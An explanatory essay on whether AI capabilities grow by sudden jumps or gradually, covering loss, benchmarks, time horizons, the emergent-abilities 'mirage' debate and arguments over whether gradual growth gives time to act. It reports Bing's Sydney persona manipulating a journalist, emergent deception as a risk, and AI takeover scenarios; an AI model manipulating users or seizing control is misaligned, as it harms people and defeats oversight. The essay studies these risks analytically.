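# Why steadily improving AI can be dangerous without sudden jumps in ability, and what this means for measuring it

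## What do "sudden" and "gradual" mean when said of AI capabilities?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, as are AI agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Each generation can do things that the one before could not. People disagree about how dangerous this is, and part of the disagreement is about how abilities grow. Some people who warn of danger assume that a dangerous ability will appear in a new model without notice, while some who are less worried assume that it will build up visibly and leave time to act. People on both sides use "sudden" and "gradual" without saying which quantity they mean, or whether they mean sudden in time, in the size of the model, or in somebody's awareness of it. These differences are easier to see with some knowledge of how developers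 train and test the models.

### Training and loss

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over text that often totals trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a base model is generally not yet suited to any practical use.

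Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with examples of instructions and good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code compiles. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that calls the model and connects it to tools) lets it apply the knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as an open question how much of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

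Pretraining has a natural score. Take a text that the model did not see in training, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $N$ the number of tokens. This average is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 after seeing the first three words, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. A probability of 0.05 would add 3.0, and a probability of 1 would add nothing.

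The loss $L$ is also called log-perplexity, because raising $e$ to the power $L$ gives the perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is the score of a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent measures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Both describe only the base model and, as Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, do not depend on reinforcement learning.

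### Benchmarks and time horizons

People mostly want a language model for tasks such as answering exam questions, translating a contract or repairing a program, rather than for predicting text. Researchers call these downstream tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually the share of correct answers, so that different models can be compared on the same test. The score is a poor measure of ability if the questions were in the model's training data, which is hard to rule out when that data includes much of the internet.

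A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tally by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the time skilled humans need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on mostly software tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. On tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than the person.

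### Emergent abilities

As developers add computation, data and parameters, loss falls along a smooth curve, and has done so over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks did not always improve as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of exceptions. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some point, then climbs well above it.

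"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of arithmetic, tested by adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores didn't rise until 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on the model's data and design as well as the task.

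*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) compares the competing definitions and finds this one the most used. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that the formal wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the argument needs both. An ability that improved a little with each larger model would also fit the definition, because it would be missing in the smallest models and present in the largest.

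A capability that rises suddenly as models are scaled up need not rise suddenly in time. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. In 2020, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. In 2022, Google's PaLM did better than chance with the same general kind of architecture and roughly eight times the computation. The improvement looks abrupt on a chart of performance against scale, but it took two years.

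The idea alarmed safety researchers because testing a small model is a cheaper way to look for dangerous abilities before anyone builds a large one. If a dangerous ability doesn't show up at all in the small model, the test gives no warning. CSET gives the example of models that, at a certain scale, become able to find and exploit critical software flaws. Defenders would have a harder time than if the skill had developed predictably. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might emerge in the same way. Researchers have since disputed whether the jumps come from the models or from the way the tests score them.

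### Gradual, slow, predictable, noticed

Growth is *gradual* when each new model is only somewhat better than the last on the measure in question. It is *slow* when it takes a long time. It is *predictable* when people can forecast it, with a stated error, from earlier or smaller models. It is *noticed* when people know that it is happening. People often assume that gradual growth is also slow, predictable and noticed, but it need not be any of these.

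AI capabilities can improve quickly without a large jump from one model to the next. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a new model came out each month exactly on that trend, each would have a horizon about a fifth longer than the one before, which few would call a jump, yet the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. Progress in 2025 followed a similar pattern, but more slowly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with a historical figure of about 210, and saw no very large jumps.

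Whether progress looks sudden or gradual also depends on the measure. OpenAI's published loss figures show little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from one larger model. Progress in those years would have looked slow if measured only by loss, but time horizons were doubling every seven months or faster.

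A steady curve can also be hard to predict. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted lines to the same loss figures, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the old line through 2026 would have underestimated the pace by a factor of about seven. Even a correct forecast of the loss would not have shown what the models could do at each level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked in a quote published by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

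A forecast of time horizons shows a milder version of the problem. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24. By early March, the newest model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. It may have been, but the 95% interval around the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the six or seven hours expected from the old trend. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They used new and harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they make the January guess look more reasonable than it did in March.

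The reverse combination is familiar from any kitchen: water comes to the boil abruptly, at a temperature that anyone can look up.

Finally, gradual progress can seem sudden because people notice it late. Wei and colleagues went back to six of their emergent tasks and measured the loss on the correct answers instead of the share of answers that were exactly right. The loss had been improving even in small models that scored near chance, but the chart most people looked at didn't show this. In other cases, someone has the data but doesn't share it. OpenAI had loss figures for models going back to 2022 but published them only in November 2026. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought because competitors can see from the numbers where the company stands.

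A publicly charted trend can still surprise people. METR's time-horizon chart had been public for most of a year by February 2026, when the Coast FM news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described the mood over the chart's latest point as panicked. The story quotes a British technology entrepreneur on how steady doubling feels: "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything."

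### Ability, outcome and risk

A model's capability, or ability, is what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, even if it usually does something else. People therefore sometimes discover an ability long after training has ended. For example, asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics without further training.

An outcome is what happens in the world once people use the ability, and it can lag far behind. METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software, and have success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten context. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found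 in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is a difference in ability, because messy tasks are harder than tidy ones. But it also means that nobody can infer a model's effect on a company directly from a benchmark chart.

CSET describes an experiment in which the policy research organisation RAND measured an outcome directly. Groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for a biological attack. The models did not seem to help. They were the models of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about present ones, but the design is instructive because it compared the plans people made rather than testing what the models knew about biology. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out the trials.

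Risk of harm is a third thing, meaning how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be. It depends on who has the model and what safeguards are in place. A model that can find flaws in software has the same ability whether the software's maintainers or a thief uses it, but the risk is greater with the thief. Larger models are also more likely to memorise passages of their training text, which creates a risk that private information leaks out. Wei and colleagues cite work in which removing duplicate passages from the training data reduced memorising and improved the models' performance, so the risk fell while ability rose. This risk can exist without an emergent ability, because memorising can simply increase with model size.

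The thesis is that AI capabilities can grow gradually and still cause serious harm, whether by crossing thresholds where outcomes change, by having small effects that accumulate, or by improving faster than people respond. If that is right, people might not see the danger in time even without sudden jumps, and safety plans have to rely on forecasts and measurements and account for their errors.

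## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the way tests are scored?

A year after Wei and colleagues published their charts, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) suggested that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. It argued that a model's chance of producing each correct token rises smoothly with its size, and that common ways of scoring a test make this rise look like a sudden jump. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the idea began when Rylan Schaeffer, then a graduate student, noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with the way people measured it. The models in the experiments are now very old, but the core of the argument is arithmetic and still holds.

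### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a cliff

Suppose that the right answer to a question is $L$ tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability $p$. Exact match, a very common scoring rule, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of a point is

$$A = p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

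| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When a model's per-token accuracy $p$ improves from 0.50 to 0.80, it makes three fewer mistakes on average in a ten-token answer, but its exact-match score rises only from about zero to 11%. Improving from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as large a step in $p$, but it raises the score by 49 percentage points.

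To bring in the size of the model, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token, $\ell$, falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so $p = e^{-\ell}$ and

$$A(N) = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

Halving the loss therefore replaces the score with its square root. Under a power law, multiplying a model's size by a certain factor always halves the loss, so models that each differ in size by that factor might score 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. Someone who saw only the first two scores would not expect the fourth, even though the loss halved at every step.

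Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. For a single question, the multiplication is still exact if $p$ means the chance of getting a token right after getting all the earlier ones right. But real tests mix easy and hard questions, and the model masters the easy ones first, so the average score rises more gradually.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer is a single letter and there is nothing to multiply. Here the model gets a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case as a continuous score $Z_s$ for a model of scale $s$, and a test that reports only how often the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

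$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

If a model is just below the threshold on most questions, a small improvement can lift it above the threshold on many of them at once. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps slightly higher each week, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost none to almost certain over a short period.

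### Testing the idea

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they scored the outputs by exact match, results on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. The jump disappeared, and scores improved steadily with model size. Since the outputs were the same, the jump must have come from the scoring.

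Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which several developers had tested their models. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable scoring rules, but at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 rules showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two rules, exact match and multiple choice. Both rules are very popular, though, so they would account for many of the jumps in any case. Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, provided stronger evidence. When Schaeffer's team replaced multiple-choice scoring with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, LaMDA's jumps disappeared too.

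Some reported jumps may be luck. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure of about a million seems to be a mistake). With that many combinations, a few would probably show a jump by chance.

Finally, they tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any, in models that work with images. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored each network by the share of photographs it reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability appeared suddenly at some cutoffs. They got the same effect with models that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model got several characters right in a row. These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump. To judge whether it produced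 the jumps reported in language models, we have to rely on the evidence from arithmetic and BIG-Bench.

In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics". They were more careful in the published version, writing that the choice of metric can explain the observations and that language models might still have emergent abilities. Coverage of the result wasn't always as careful. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

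### Small tests miss small successes

A test with few questions can also hide progress. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right a quarter of the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that cannot add. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

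Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to measure such low success rates without writing more questions. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can attempt the same question many times and give different answers. Their method, PassUntil, keeps drawing answers until $r$ of them are right. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is

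$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

In practice they set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up after a limit such as 100,000 attempts. This let them detect a success rate of one in 20,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

This makes it possible to check whether weak models are already on the curve that leads to success. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula for $A(N)$ into a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln A) = \alpha \ln N + \text{constant}$$

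Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted curves of this kind to their results, and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best prediction was on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. With a second series of models, the same method overshot the true score by 2.9% on HumanEval and by 19% on a task that asks for the name of a film from a row of emoji. Even the 19% error is respectable, because the true score was only 0.26% and researchers often cite the emoji task as an example of emergence. But the forecasts did not reach far, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for the fit.

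Hu and colleagues tried eight other tasks, which require a model to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. On five of them, improvement was faster than the straight line and sped up as the models got larger. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts. The curves are smooth, but the researchers could only fit them afterwards, not predict them.

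Having many steps doesn't explain the acceleration either. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task follows the straight line, performance on the whole task falls behind it as models grow, because the hardest step limits the result. They suspect that a model contains several ways of solving a task and that a better one takes over in larger models, though they call their own test of this superficial. PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because guessing produces so many right answers that small improvements are hard to detect.

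### Why the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under scoring that gives partial credit, but argues that they can still matter. If the question is 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still wrong, and Wei thinks any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He says a smooth measure would be valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The 2022 paper reported that loss improved before the scores rose, but could not use this to predict when they would rise. PassUntil partly answers Wei's objection because it forecasts the all-or-nothing score itself, at least for small models and short extrapolations.

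Wei also denies that softer scoring always removes the jump. On a phonetic-alphabet transliteration task, the loss itself has a large kink. On another BIG-Bench task, scores rise sharply at the same model size under several partial-credit rules. Some critics say the curves would look smooth if developers trained more models of intermediate sizes. Wei replies that the curve would still have a flat part, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending that part.

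Barak agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues about $p^L$ but not that it makes emergence a mirage. Much useful work, and reasoning in particular, consists of many steps in sequence, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong too. For such work, the steep curve accurately shows how often the model succeeds. In principle, one could forecast each step separately and multiply the results, but people often don't know how to break a task into predictable steps until someone has solved it. Barak concludes that even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, people may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot.

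Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric", meaning the all-or-nothing one, and that it is not clear anyone can predict it from a related smooth one. Smooth measures may also involve hindsight bias, because researchers look for them after seeing a jump. For example, it is easy to think of counting wrong digits after a model's ability to add has suddenly improved. Some tasks have no obvious smooth measure even after a jump. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and one wrong character may make it as useless as fifty would. The paper adds that one of the best ways to discover a new ability is to release a model and watch how people use it. But people use a model for things it does well enough to be useful, so this method will also find the ability only after the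 all-or-nothing score has risen.

This is a strong objection, and it comes from people who otherwise think that dramatic jumps are rare. Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to more than 90%. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Two of the dramatic cases were GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task designed to trip up language models. In both, the larger model used at least roughly ten times as much training computation as the smaller one, so models in between might have shown a more gradual rise.

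### Jumps that survive a smooth measure

The arithmetic about $p^L$ assumes that $p$ rises smoothly. The pretraining loss does fall smoothly, but it is an average over every kind of text. Only experiments can show whether the loss also falls smoothly on the few tokens that answer a particular question.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and charted their scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese versions. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, a number specific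 to their training text and tokens. After that, the scores climbed gradually. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also charted the probability that the model gave to the right option, and found the same pattern.

Du and colleagues also dispute the LaMDA result, because a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on A will average 1.5, where lower is better, while one that always gives each option 25% will score 0.75. Neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so only improvement below 0.75 shows any ability. Du and colleagues think only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing by this standard, although they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores. If they are right, the smooth curve partly reflects models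 learning to be less confident.

Recent experiments have looked for jumps within individual training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training and ten random starting points for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The answer was a single token, so $p^L$ could not create a jump, and the researchers measured the probability of that token directly. It stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same point in training, some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, developed new patterns. When the researchers inserted the new patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability without further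 training.

It's hard to see how scoring could explain that result. But the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple. The jumps also happened during training, not between finished models of different sizes.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a gradual change can look like a sudden jump. The researchers trained small models to add, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact match. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so their chart may show a smooth curve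 or a jump depending on luck.

Zhao and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model. They made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, each with its last layers reset at random, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with some exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every copy scored near zero on MMLU. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The groups differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to reply with one of the four letters. An apparent jump in knowledge can therefore be a jump in following the test's format. Snell and colleagues also saw emergence in larger models, even with a continuous metric.

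These jumps can happen even while the overall loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that language modelling consists of a great many separate small skills, and that larger models have room to learn more of them. If a model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, the average across skills will still look smooth.

### Which disagreements are about facts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported sudden jumps in ability. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism inside the model.

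Much of the original disagreement was over what to measure rather than over facts. Schaeffer and Wei could look at the same GPT-3 outputs and agree that per-digit accuracy rose steadily while the exact-match score, the share of sums that were entirely correct, rose rather suddenly. Which of these counts as the ability to add depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone forecasting the next model should track per-digit accuracy, because it shows improvement while the exact-match score is still near zero, but someone who intends to rely on the sums should track the exact-match score. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debate about metrics and thresholds misses the point, because an ability is emergent if it arises from the interaction of simple parts and does not reduce to what each part does. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help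 anyone choose between the two measures.

In small models, the probability of a right answer can jump regardless of how the test is scored. To check a claim of emergence, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, comparing questions of similar difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking inside the model for progress before the visible jump. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, one of the best-known examples, disappears under a continuous score. For the largest models, nobody knows how common real jumps are. To find out, a developer would have to train the same large model many times from different starting points. Even a small model was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues to retrain repeatedly from scratch, so they reset its last layers instead.

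## If abilities grow without jumps, does it follow that danger will be seen in time?

Many people took the case against sudden jumps as good news about safety, reasoning that if a dangerous ability can only build up gradually, people will see it coming and have time to deal with it. Not everyone who offers this reassurance argues from gradual growth, and some claimed less than the headlines suggest.

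### Who draws the conclusion

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because larger models seemed unpredictable. That May, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) presented Schaeffer's work as an answer to this fear. Its writer, Katharine Miller, concluded that nobody needs to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Schaeffer was more careful, saying that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Seeing AGI coming doesn't mean being able to stop it, and Schaeffer and his colleagues draw no conclusion about safety in their paper.

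The computer scientist Andrew Ng expects AI to learn deception as gradually as children do. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (Ng, 2024) describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her little brother to send Ng to the wrong room, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard the whole plan. He is confident that there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance", provided developers keep monitoring their systems and red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses).

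The boldest wording is in the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which announced a paper by Lu and colleagues, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* The team ran thousands of experiments on tasks the models had not seen before and concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities came from memory, skill with language, and in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt). The announcement calls language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and says that larger ones are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. It also quotes Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, as saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

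This is an argument that the dangerous ability is absent, not that it will grow slowly enough to watch. The experimental results may well hold for the models tested, but the forecast about reasoning was wrong. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's Pachocki (2026), describes reasoning models that carry out research projects. Developers built these by adding reinforcement learning to pretrained models, not just by making the models larger.

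Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also concludes that there is "plenty of time", but on the grounds that progress seemed to be slowing. The essay responds to a popular illustration of exponential growth, in which someone pours water into the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years, almost no water is visible. After 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. Brookings considers such analogies misleading because exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite system, and larger training runs already seemed to bring diminishing returns.

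The slowdown did not last, as the growth of METR's time horizons in 2026 shows, though nothing guarantees the next doubling. The lake example also doesn't support the idea that smooth growth is safe, because the growth there is perfectly smooth and the end still comes as a surprise. Brookings doesn't rely on smoothness, and it calls alignment (making AI systems do what people want) a major unsolved problem.

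### The steps in between

Ng gets from gradual growth to safety in a few sentences, but the argument has several steps. Abilities grow gradually, so people can forecast them; so somebody will measure them; so the people who matter will notice; so they will act; and their action will come in time. Each step has its own requirements:

- **Forecasting** requires a trend in the ability that matters, rather than in average performance, and the trend has to continue.
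- **Measuring** requires a test for that ability, a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, and someone who will pay for both before the model is in wide use.
- **Noticing** requires that the results reach people who can do something about them, and that those people understand what the results mean.
- **Acting** requires enough agreement that the danger justifies the cost, and some way to bind competitors who disagree.
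- **Acting in time** requires that safeguards be ready before the harm occurs, which depends on how long they take to build and how fast the ability is growing.

Some of these steps can partly make up for others. A developer who fails to forecast an ability may still catch it in testing, though with less time to respond. But better forecasts don't help if nobody acts on them.

### Learning from weaker systems

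The best argument that people will see the danger in time is that gradual growth lets them practise. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can study a weak form of a problem before they face the strong one, and make their mistakes while mistakes still do little harm.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) contrasts a "discontinuous world", in which people can only rehearse for the arrival of AGI, with a continuous one, in which they make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The company has therefore made releasing models step by step a principle. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

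OpenAI had described its early caution over GPT-2 as a product of the old belief in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, disputed this in Fortune (2025), saying the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage, just as it now recommends. If he is right, expecting gradual progress is no reason to be less careful with a new model.

Small failures sometimes teach people how to avoid larger ones. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and sent jealous, angry messages when this failed. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare. Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) uses the case to show that developers can fix bad behaviour, and argues that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, gives people "more than one shot at the goal". Collier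 accepts that what worked on a 2023 chatbot may not work on much more capable systems.

Collier was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that if anyone uses present methods to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything), it will kill everyone, and that people will have only one chance to get its goals right.

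The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who argues against this scenario on the grounds that progress is likely to be gradual. He thinks large, sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, and he expects the step from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, rather than the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered. In his view, the book skips this period, which is the most important one. Researchers could use vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment during it, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

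MacAskill therefore replaces one enormous problem with a series of smaller ones. The first is whether people can align or control a system slightly below human level. The second is whether people and that system can together align one at human level. All of them then work on the next system. He also draws on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's point that people may have only one attempt at aligning the first system that could take over, but can still learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures.

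MIRI's side denies that the book depends on a sudden leap. Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), says the book's story deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity. He agrees that studying weaker systems helps, but objects that it may still fall short because people would be practising on an easier problem. Similarly, lessons from earlier space missions would help engineers stop a killer asteroid, but if it were found late, they would still have only one try. Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that real-world power may change abruptly even when ability doesn't.

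A smooth capability curve doesn't show how much the lessons learned on one model will help with a much stronger one, so this has to be tested. OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The chance to learn from weaker models is therefore a good reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain, but a much weaker reason to expect success.

MacAskill and Collier use it only in the first way, and neither supports Ng's confidence. In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40%, which he calls high but not extremely high, and he rejects the idea that everything will be fine as long as the trends hold. In a comment on Harms's post, Collier says she would agree with a book claiming "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

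### How much smooth growth contributes

Smooth progress is easier to forecast, but only the quantity on the curve can be forecast this way, and a forecast of a model's loss doesn't show which abilities the model will have. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, accepted this but expected the range of abilities to be limited. A model that learns to predict human writing should acquire only the kinds of ability that humans have, though perhaps to a superhuman degree. He contrasted this with programs that learn by trial and error, such as the Go player AlphaZero. Language models now also learn a lot by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, so the limit is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

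A trend can also change after holding steady for years. Bensinger recalls that in 2018 Christiano, who probably did more than any other researcher to popularise the idea of continuous progress, gave a 30% chance of an abrupt takeoff. In 2022, Christiano said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he then lost. Anyone who argues that AI will be safe because its abilities grow gradually should therefore allow for a substantial chance that the growth will not stay gradual.

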